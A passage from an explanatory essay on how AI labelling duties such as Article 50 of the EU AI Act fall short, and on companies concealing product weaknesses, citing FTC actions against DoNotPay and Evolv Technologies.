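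Some legal disclosure duties are similarly general. Blanchard and colleagues discuss Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable. Ruth could learn from such a label that a machine wrote the answer about the blood thinner, but not whether to check it.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, because they advertise the same products that carry their disclaimers. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One case ended in a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had no evidence for its marketing claim that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Another concerned Evolv Technologies, which sold an AI scanner for detecting weapons. Blanchard and colleagues report that the scanner failed to detect handguns and that the company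 removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. A guard who relied on the scanner would have had little chance of learning beforehand what it failed to detect.
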